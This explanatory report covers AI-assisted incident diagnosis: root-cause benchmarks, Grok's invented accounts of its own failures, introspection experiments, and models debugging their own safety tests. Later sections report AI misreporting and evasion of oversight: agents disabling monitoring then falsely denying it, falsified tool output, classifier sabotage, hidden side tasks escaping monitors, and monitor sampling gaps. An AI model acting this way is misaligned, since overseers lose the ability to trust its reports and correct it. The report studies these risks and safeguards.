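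Withholding metrics or logs lowered the models' accuracy, but withholding traces often raised it, by up to 7 percentage points. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on which service had called which, overlooking other connections such as two services running on the same machine.

### Invented causes and the scores that reward them

Companies also use language models to suggest a cause from the written description of an incident. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause and asked eight models to supply it. The models had no logs, metrics or tools.

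The researchers then checked by hand 375 causes suggested by GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and 7 of those matched the reported cause precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 reasoning errors. The models declined to give a cause only 16 times.

A summary with the cause removed may not contain enough information for anyone to identify it, so the low accuracy is weak evidence of how well these models would investigate with proper access. It is more worrying that they answered anyway. In one incident, a configuration change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, prevented Google's customers from attaching files to support requests. A model attributed the problem to a "backend service, API, or database", although the summary contained no evidence for any of these.

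That answer still scored high on two of the automatic metrics, which compare its wording with the official explanation. Such explanations often have the form "A happened because of B". The summary already describes A, so a model can repeat it, invent B and match much of the official text.

ROUGE-L, one of these scores, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. A common version is

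F = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the length of that sequence and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. Suppose the official cause is "file uploads failed due to a configuration change in the load balancer", which has 12 words. The wrong answer "file uploads failed due to a bug in the storage database" has 11 words and shares a sequence of 8, so it scores 16/23, or about 0.70. The correct answer "a bad load balancer setting broke attachments" has 7 words and shares only 3, so it scores 6/19, or about 0.32.

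BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, was not much better at separating correct causes from incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 averaged about 80 to 82 out of 100 on the five companies' reports, yet only 34 of its 125 hand-checked causes were correct. A company that used such scores to choose a diagnostic tool could pick the one that best restated the problem.

The manual check did not include GPT-5.2, the newest model in the benchmark. Later models may be more willing to say they lack evidence, but these results can't show it.

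### Faults in a GPU serving stack

Scheinert and colleagues ran the test closest to a real serving layer. They served a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model with vLLM on machines with Nvidia A100 GPUs. Four copies of the model shared the traffic, which arrived through a gateway at five requests per second. The researchers then injected four faults into three of the copies, one at a time:

- 16 threads of extra work for the processor (CPU)
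- a memory leak of 8 gigabytes
- a one-second delay in incoming network traffic
- a cut in the GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts.

The comparison covered 24 methods, including random choice, with 30 injections of each fault. All were statistical or based on traces and logs, and none used a language model. Each method received the time of the injection and had to choose the faulty part from six candidates, so the task was much easier than finding a fault in a large service. The table shows how often each method's first choice was correct.

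| Method | CPU load | Memory leak | Network delay | GPU power limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| NSigma | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| BARO | 13% | 77% | 33% | 20% |
| MicroRank, using traces | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The better statistical methods transferred well for faults that ordinary servers also have. NSigma's near-perfect results on two of these faults are partly due to the short list of candidates, since it found only 38.9% of the faulty components in Bi and colleagues' cases. Trace-based methods transferred badly. Traces work best when a request passes through many services, but here most of the work happened inside one engine, which processed many requests together. Adding logs and traces to BARO did not improve its top-ranked answer for any of the four faults, although Scheinert and colleagues describe methods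 that combine several kinds of data as the most accurate.

Five of the six methods examined more closely often blamed the gateway, where requests queued up, instead of the faulty copy of the model. The sixth blamed another component that helped distribute requests. As in the microservice tests, the methods tended to focus on the visible symptom instead of the cause.

No method reliably found the GPU fault. The highest score was 11 of 30 (37%), and always naming the same copy would have scored 10. Cutting the power limit slowed the model down but barely changed the GPU measurements that the methods received, because the serving software reserves a fixed share of the GPU however fast it runs. Better statistics would not have solved this. An agent that could check the power limit might have found the fault quickly, since the utility used to lower the limit can also display it.

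Some measurements were misleading even for people who knew the system. When the memory leak shut down one copy of the model, the remaining copies handled larger batches, so the number of prompt tokens processed per second went up even though individual requests took longer. An investigator who saw only the higher throughput could have concluded that the system was doing better.

In a separate trial, the researchers let a root-cause analysis (RCA) method restart whichever copy it blamed. The method correctly identified a copy with an overloaded processor, and service recovered after the restart. The measured time to first token did not reflect the system's reduced capacity in the meantime, probably because vLLM started timing each request only when it left the queue.

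All four injected faults affected speed or availability. The researchers left out software bugs and configuration mistakes, a serious gap for anyone interested in silent degradation. Scheinert and colleagues cite a study of 929 bugs in five inference engines, in which more than 35% caused wrong output, hangs or other symptoms without a crash.

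## Asking the affected model what went wrong

An agent investigating an outage can usually read logs, metrics and source code. People without that access often ask the misbehaving chatbot what happened. The best-known cases involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on Musk's social network, X, where it replies publicly to users who mention it, so its explanation of a failure can spread before xAI gives its own.

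### Grok's accounts of its suspension

On August 11, 2025, X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. Users then asked Grok why, and it gave at least six answers, which Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*, and Al-Sibai, in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, collected:

- It had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza.
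- X had judged some of its responses antisemitic.
- It had quoted American homicide statistics by race (in a reply in French).
- The cause might be "bugs or mass reports" (in a reply in Portuguese).
- A glitch had made it write inappropriate posts.
- There had been no suspension, and the screenshots were fake.

Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it. Al-Sibai doubted that the full story would ever come out, so one of Grok's six explanations may be right. But users couldn't tell which, because Grok gave all six equally fluently.

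In one of the denials, the model argued, "If [my account] were suspended, I couldn't reply to you!" This shows that the account wasn't suspended at the moment of the reply, but not whether it had been suspended in the previous half hour. A suspension stops the account from posting and leaves nothing in the text that the model receives later. Each reply also came from a separate request, with a different question and often a different language, which probably explains much of the variation.

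### What reaches the model

A model works from the tokens in its context, including the results of any tools it has called. Unless the harness or a tool provides the information, it isn't told which machine is processing the request, the numerical precision of its weights or how many other users are in the queue. The table shows what this means for some deployment-stack faults.

| Fault | What reaches the model | What the model could report |
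|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | Both instructions | The conflict, with quotations |
| A file cut off halfway | The first half | The abrupt ending |
| Deleted history | The remaining text | At most, a reference to something missing |
| A sampling bug | Its own earlier reply, with the wrong word in it | A word that looks out of place |
| Lower precision or a faulty chip | The same text, processed slightly differently | Unclear |
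| Bad routing or heavy traffic | Nothing | A guess |

Suppose that a slow response could be due to a routing error (A) or a shortage of memory (B), and that both would leave the model with the same context, c, and the same calculations to perform. The model is then equally likely to give any particular reply, r, in either case:

P(r | c, A) = P(r | c, B)

By Bayes' rule, it follows that

P(A | r, c) / P(B | r, c) = P(A | c) / P(B | c)

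If an engineer thinks a routing error is three times as likely as a memory shortage before asking the model, the answer should not change that estimate, however detailed it is. Like a textbook, the answer might still mention a possibility the engineer had overlooked.

The model answers anyway because it has learned from many apologies, status updates and postmortems, and can produce a plausible answer to a question about a failure whether or not the failure happened. The blog AI Weirdness gave ChatGPT an invented history of urging a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and ChatGPT apologized. A question such as "Why did you break?" makes an invented answer more likely, because it presupposes that something broke and that the model knows why.

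Tools can supply real evidence, but they can also return other people's guesses. In July 2025 xAI reported, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Grok 4 searched the web when asked for its surname because it had none. Some searches returned a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and Grok gave that as its answer. xAI also said that when asked "What do you think?", Grok looked up what the company or Musk had said on the subject. A model that searches the web to explain its own failure may likewise be summarizing what users have posted about it.

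### How xAI explained two earlier failures

xAI did publish a cause for each of two scandals earlier in 2025, one of which produced the "MechaHitler" meme. In both, Grok could have seen part of the cause in its context but would have needed company records for the rest.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics. When asked why, it replied that its "creators at xAI" had directed it to address the subject. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (404 Media, 2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok was therefore right that it had an instruction, but its answer made the instruction sound like company policy. According to *Musk's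 xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its normal review and violated its policies. An instruction in the prompt looks the same to the model whether or not anyone approved it.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. The next day, Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later gave a fuller account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot had restored old instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions by ablation, as Anthropic would later do with Claude Code's system prompt, and blamed three of them. One encouraged Grok to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was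 answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human". Together they led Grok to echo any hatred already in a thread.

Grok could presumably have quoted those lines on July 8, but its context wouldn't have shown that they were obsolete or when the update had gone live. It also couldn't have measured each line's effect from inside one conversation. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

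After xAI's statement appeared, Grok told a user that deprecated code had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". This closely matches the company's account, most likely because Grok was repeating it, so the agreement adds no independent support.

xAI's account deserves some scrutiny too. The company had promised in May to publish Grok's system prompts, but Willison found that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the published history. If the old instructions came in through a separate code path, as xAI said, that would explain their absence. It also meant that outsiders couldn't check the most important part of the explanation.

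### Mistaking the chatbot for the company

Grok tends to use "we" when writing about its failures, and xAI posts official statements from the same account, so a generated reply is easy to mistake for a company statement. Gizmodo (2025) wrote that X had described the cause of the August suspension as "inappropriate posts", but the article quotes that phrase only from a reply by Grok, and X had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment.

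In January 2026 Reuters ran a story headlined *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'*. The story was based on Grok's statement that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" and were urgently fixing them. When CBS News asked xAI for comment, the company replied only "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters accurately attributed the explanation to Grok, but a reader could easily have concluded that xAI had investigated and found a cause, when the evidence for this was the chatbot's own output.

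In August 2026, Grok began answering some questions with strings of unrelated words. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) describes one user who asked for a PDF and got several paragraphs of them. The Grok account on X told a user that this was a "rare temporary generation glitch". *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, gives the rest of the reply, which said that xAI's public status page showed every service working without incident and advised starting a new chat or generating the answer again.

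The fault seemed to affect only Grok.com, so the Grok that answered on X was probably healthy. It still had no visible evidence beyond the complaint and a status page that didn't show the problem. "Generation glitch" only restated the symptom. "Rare" may have been correct, because TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault and thought it affected a small group. But Grok had no way to count affected users from a single reply. Its advice to refresh the session was better than its diagnosis, because refreshing often helped, although some users still got gibberish after several attempts.

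xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Yet the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, records that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug. The likeliest source is the bot's reply. If so, one AI system guessed at a cause and another entered the guess in a reference database as a company's admission.

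### Whether models notice changes inside themselves

Some faults change a model's calculations without changing the text it processes. Lower numerical precision, for instance, slightly alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. If a model could detect unusual activations, its reports might contain evidence that is missing from its context.

An Anthropic study first released in October 2025 tested a version of this ability. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference is a vector, v, that roughly represents "all caps". Lindsey then added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation:

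a′ = a + s × v

where a is the normal activation at a chosen layer and s sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model noticed one. In some runs, Lindsey injected nothing.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Production models almost never reported an injection in the control runs. In the all-caps example, Opus 4.1 reported something unusual before writing any words that could have revealed the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output.

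Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if it is accurate and grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must also influence the description inside the model, not through the model's earlier output. If a model calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, the description is accurate but ungrounded. Grok's remark about deprecated code has the same weakness. Even in the successful runs, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injected thought and named the concept. The model may have invented further details, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

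Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a real serving fault. Researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it on the next turn. The model described the word as an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word, it described the word as intentional. Opus 4.1 was apparently comparing the word with its own earlier activations. A sampling bug, like the one that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, also puts words into a reply that the model's calculations did not favour, so a model might sometimes report them as unintended. But it could detect only that a word was unexpected, not whether the cause was a compiler, a chip or a person editing the transcript.

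Later experiments found signs of the same ability in open models and showed that it depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied that anything had happened, even though its middle layers contained clear signs of the injection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.61 bits to 1.05, so the document did more than make the model likelier to say yes. A perfect answer would carry about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9), so the model was still far from reliable at naming the concept.

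A model's report that it is working normally is therefore weak evidence. The same Qwen model denied or reported a change depending on what else was in its prompt, and Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to avoid introspection.

Naming the change seems to be harder than noticing it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often detected an injection correctly but then guessed the wrong concept, often "apple". They raised no false alarms in 30 control runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama, but with samples that small, the actual false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% and 6%. The paper also tests whether an injection just makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. On control questions, injections often made the models less likely to say yes, which supports genuine detection, although the results at some layers did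 look like a bias towards yes.

Detection also depends on what the researchers inject. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests 500 concepts, of which 242 had detection rates of at least 32%. The concept's vector alone explained 44% of the variation in detection rates. Serving faults may be even harder to detect, because every vector in these experiments stood for a named concept, such as bread, while rounding errors spread across thousands of calculations may not resemble any concept.

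Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if the fault were rare. The Codex sampling bug, for example, affected at most 25 sessions in 10,000. Suppose a model detected it as often as Qwen detected injections at its best, and gave false alarms in 0.6% of healthy sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it would flag about 10 affected sessions and 60 healthy ones, so one report in seven would be correct. The reports would be more useful for a fault that affected a whole group of servers, because engineers could compare the rate of reports from those servers with the rate elsewhere.

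### Using the answer as a lead

Models are most helpful when they report on text they have received. A coding agent can point out that one instruction requires short answers while another requires a full explanation, that a file stops halfway through a function, or that a tool keeps returning a permission error. An engineer can confirm any of these in minutes by checking the captured prompt or the tool's log.

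In February 2025, X users pointed out that Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to inspection, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and said the company had reverted it as soon as people noticed. Reading the prompt let users find the faulty instruction, but they needed someone inside xAI to explain how it got there.

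It therefore makes sense to ask a model to quote its instructions before asking it to explain its behaviour. A model can misquote its prompt or make one up, so the next step is to ask again in several new sessions. If the answers all contain the same unusual sentence, word for word, it is probably in the prompt or on a web page that every session found. If the answers differ as much as Grok's did in August 2025, the model is probably guessing.

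The same approach can reveal missing history. A user can ask the model to list the messages it has received and compare the list with the conversation on the screen. That could have exposed the overwritten turns that Pandey and Singh found, because those turns would have been missing from the model's list. It would have worked less well for Claude Code's deleted reasoning, since a user who had never seen the full reasoning would have had nothing to compare the model's list with.

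## Models that debug the tests and monitors applied to them

AI companies also use models to debug the tests that measure those same models. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Evaluation infrastructure is the software that sets up each task, runs the model on it, records what the model does and calculates a score.

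The test harness can affect a result as much as the model does. One test asked Opus 4.6 to speed up low-level code, and Anthropic's threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. According to Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental harness. That was more than double its speedup under the standard setup, which was therefore below the threshold.

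### Why Anthropic judged the risk small

Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure designed to measure it. The company thinks this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in the model.

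The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests that found no such goals may have run on software that the model had helped to debug. But Anthropic also had evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, which ran their own tests, and from its own researchers, who spent several person-weeks studying the model's internal workings.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. It also said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

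Anthropic also warns that as models improve and schedules tighten, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. This could happen even if the model has no goals of its own.

### How later reports treat the practice

In April, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Its table of contents lists no counterpart to the earlier section on evaluation integrity under time pressure. The card describes a new precaution, a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use an early version widely, intended to make sure the model would not damage internal infrastructure. This partly addresses the earlier concern, because the review came before the model had broad access to the company's systems.

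In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released the same day, Anthropic admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The update covers the risk that a model might tamper with the results of safety research, but excludes "honest mistakes". That exclusion is reasonable in a report on misalignment, but an honest mistake in a test can also lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

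Anthropic has since come to rely on Claude even more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code merged into the company's production codebases, and that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detect gains in capability. In a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not the use of Claude for debugging.

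### Honest mistakes

A model that debugs its own tests can mislead its developers by making an ordinary mistake, by favouring explanations that suit it or related models, or by deceiving them on purpose. Ordinary mistakes are the best documented. Opus 4.6 fully identified the cause of 117 of the 335 cloud failures in OpenRCA (34.9%). Bugs in test software are probably easier to find, since engineers can usually rerun a test, but a model with this record will still sometimes misidentify the cause.

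METR noticed that Opus 4.6 often seemed to rationalize incomplete work, describing a problem as "directionally correct", "expected" or "unlikely to affect core functionality". This could make such mistakes harder to catch, because an engineer in a hurry could easily take a remark like this as a reason to leave a bug in place. METR saw the habit as a possible sign that the model tends to obscure what it is doing, though overconfidence would look much the same.

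Faults in safety tests can also go unnoticed until after publication. One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, measures how often a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reported a success rate of 18% for Opus 4.6 when the monitor could read its reasoning. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true rate was probably lower. Nothing suggests that Claude caused the problems, which probably made it look more dangerous than it was. But METR became slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

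### Favouring the model's own work

When a model fails a safety test, the investigator has to decide whether the model misbehaved or the test was broken. A Claude investigator might be too lenient with another Claude model because it recognizes the style, finds the reasoning familiar or knows who wrote it. The best evidence for this bias comes from studies in which AI models grade answers, including their own.

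*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions. All eight ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Claude Opus ranked its own about one place higher (0.97), and the two GPT models showed the largest effects. The size of the bias depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Opus placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first. Terra, one of the GPT models, was the harshest of the eight on its own answers when scoring them, but it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

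A more detailed marking scheme does not remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that graded answers against lists of specific requirements. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 mean that a judge favours its own work. On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge recognized as its own. Familiarity did not fully explain the effect, because the ratio among the answers that each judge found most predictable was still 1.48 for code, though only 1.03 for medical answers. The bias also grew with answer length, probably because long answers are harder to evaluate. That is a concern for debugging, where the records can be very long.

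Anthropic tested for a similar bias in a setting closer to its own safety work. Claude models read records of AI agents at work and scored how safely the agents had behaved, from 0 to 10. Some of the agents had done something unacceptable, such as misleading the user. The prompt attributed each record to either Claude or another company's model, although every record came from a model outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably higher scores when the prompt named Claude as the source. The difference was less than 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports a similarly small difference for Mythos Preview and a larger one for Sonnet 4.6.

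These results are encouraging for the larger models, but the test measured only the effect of a label. In normal use, a grader may see no label but still recognize Claude's work by its style, and the coding study found a strong bias in that situation. A difference of 0.2 points could also account for most of the gap between two models whose average scores were 0.3 points apart.

Findings about self-preference in grading are a good guide to diagnosis when the investigator must decide whether the model or the test failed, because it is in effect grading the model's behaviour. They are a poor guide to most serving faults. A low cache hit rate, for example, doesn't reflect on Claude unless Claude wrote the caching code. An investigator can also run experiments that contradict its first impression, which a grader usually can't, but it chooses which logs to read and when to stop, and bias could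 affect both choices. None of these studies measured self-preference in diagnosis, so its size there is unknown.

### Deliberate misdirection

A model could deliberately hold back safety research by giving its developers false answers. Anthropic's sabotage risk report lists this as a possible route to harm, including false answers to small questions such as "what's causing this bug?" Each false answer would look like an ordinary mistake, but to do serious damage, the model would have to give many of them without its error rate becoming suspicious. Anthropic expects its monitoring to be less effective for proposing hypotheses and interpreting results than for other parts of research, and much of diagnosis consists of those two tasks.

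Neither Anthropic nor METR documents a case of a model giving a false diagnosis to mislead its developers. Anthropic also reports no sign that Opus 4.6 strategically tampered with its safety tests in a way that would have affected the company's decisions about risk.

Anthropic looked for related behaviour by asking models to write a classifier (a program that flags certain content) in a scenario designed to make them dislike the classifier's purpose. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the classifier, while the older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time. In one case, Opus 4.1 set a standard so strict that the classifier would rarely flag anything. Anthropic concedes that the scenario was contrived. It also reran 9,000 of its employees' past Claude Code requests with Opus 4.6 and flagged no sabotage. If the check caught every case, the true rate on similar requests was probably below about 1 in 3,000.

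There is better evidence that models sometimes conceal how they completed a task. Opus 4.6 occasionally falsified the output of tools that had failed, and earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively obscured their actions in rare cases. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents doing routine coding work had weakened its internal safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation", but the behaviour could be a "benign" case of an agent being too persistent. Neither agent was diagnosing a fault, but a similar denial could badly mislead someone trying to diagnose one.

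No deliberately false diagnosis has been documented, but this is only moderately reassuring because a skilful one would be hard to tell from an honest error. In one exercise, Anthropic gave an automated auditor ten models with planted quirks, and it found seven of the quirks. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming on research, which could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

### When a successful fix confirms the diagnosis

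Engineers might reply that the investigator's motives don't matter, because the right fix will make the fault disappear and the wrong one won't. How strong this check is depends on how often the symptom would disappear after a wrong diagnosis. If a correct fix always works, then

odds after the fix = odds before the fix × 1/q

where the odds compare a right diagnosis with a wrong one, and q is the chance that the symptom would disappear even if the diagnosis were wrong. The table assumes that the engineer starts out thinking the diagnosis is as likely to be right as wrong.

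| Symptom and result | q | Chance that the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| A crash in one run out of ten does not recur in 44 runs | 1% | 99% |
| An outage of a kind that clears up by itself a fifth of the time ends | 20% | 83% |
| A poor safety score improves after engineers remove the scenarios blamed for it | 100% | 50% |

Crashes are usually easy to check this way. The main danger is a change that hides the crash, perhaps by skipping the input that triggers it, so engineers should also confirm that the program still gives correct results.

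A cache hit rate is also a good check, and engineers can strengthen it by undoing the fix. If the rate falls again and then recovers when they restore the fix, the improvement is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even without this step, a biased or dishonest investigator would have little room to mislead them.

### When a low safety score becomes a "test bug"

The same reply works badly for safety tests, because the score is what is in dispute. Suppose a model misleads users in 12 of 200 scenarios. The investigator reports that a bug cut off part of the instructions, engineers rewrite the scenarios, and the model now misleads users in only two. The diagnosis may have been right, but the new scenarios may also be easier, or easier to recognize as tests. METR thought that models' ability to recognize tests weakened Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6.

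Engineers can't ignore such explanations, because tests are often broken. In two training examples that Anthropic published, Opus 4.6 got stuck and raised the possibility that it was being tested. In one, the database it had to use was essentially empty. In the other, it had to prove a theorem that it had correctly found to be false.

Correct diagnoses can still produce a misleading score if the investigator examines only the bad results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 scenarios, but bugs in the test hide three of those failures and wrongly report three others. The score is still 10. An investigator that checks only the reported failures will remove the three false ones and miss the three hidden ones, so the score will fall to seven even though the true number is 10.

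People also revise test results without any help from AI. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and the company's sabotage risk report then gave the result as 0 out of 16. The five may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

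A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, so developers have less reason to look for a bug. During training, Opus 4.6 got modestly worse at two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not explain the declines but didn't believe the model was underperforming on purpose.

Rerunning questions that have known answers is a better check. Anthropic's improved cheating detector flagged 11 solutions that the old version had missed in a web-search test. Engineers blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions. Opus 4.6 still got eight right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

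Safety tests rarely have such clear answers, but engineers can run a repaired test on a model known to misbehave. If that model passes, the repair has probably made the test too weak. Anthropic already trains misaligned models to check its auditing methods. In one exercise, a person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs without accusing either of the two harmless models. OpenAI's six auditing tasks, which are based on known misbehaviour, could serve a similar purpose. However, Anthropic's examples used weaker models than Opus 4.6, and a test that catches an obvious saboteur may miss a subtle one.

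### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to give the model read-only access, so that it can inspect the code and results but only a person can change a test or monitor. This should stop the model from weakening a monitor on its own. It also makes debugging slower, and engineers have to provide a separate copy of the system for experiments. Read-only access doesn't help when the model's explanation of a failure is false, because a person who believes the explanation will make the wrong change themselves. Anthropic requires manual review before code enters its shared codebases, but a reviewer who has accepted the diagnosis is likely to accept the matching fix.

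Logs that the investigating model cannot alter let people check what it said against what it did. A false denial like the one at OpenAI should then be easy to expose. Complete logs take up storage and may contain private data, and someone still has to read them. Anthropic's automatic monitor reviewed at least 10% of most employees' Claude Code prompts. At exactly 10%, it would miss a single false answer nine times out of ten, and a model would have to give 22 false answers for the monitor to have a 90% chance of reviewing at least one. METR recommended reviewing nearly 100%, which would take up to ten times as much computing. Even a complete log may not reveal the model's reasons, since Anthropic has little confidence that models describe their reasoning fully.

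METR also recommended using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people checking the results. If two investigators each accept 20% of false explanations, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 20%. Real models are probably somewhere in between. In the cloud tests, models from several companies tended to blame the component that reported the error. A second model from the same family offers even less protection, and Anthropic mostly relied on Opus 4.5 to grade its tests of whether Claude would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Using a competitor's model, however, may mean sharing confidential code. The second investigator should also start from the original logs, because the first one's report may leave out evidence that contradicts it.

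Having an engineer reproduce the fault is the strongest of these safeguards and usually takes the most work. The engineer triggers the fault without relying on the model's account, applies the fix and checks the result. For model-graded tests, people can reread a random sample of the records. If the grader is wrong about 1% of them, a reviewer needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each.

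Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours on reviews of this kind and chose a substantial minority of the records without using the models' scores. They found few important misses, but they read only a handful of records from SHADE-Arena, the test that turned out to have methodological problems. Thorough checking is also hardest to fit in just before a release, when Anthropic's engineers were relying on Claude to fix the tests.
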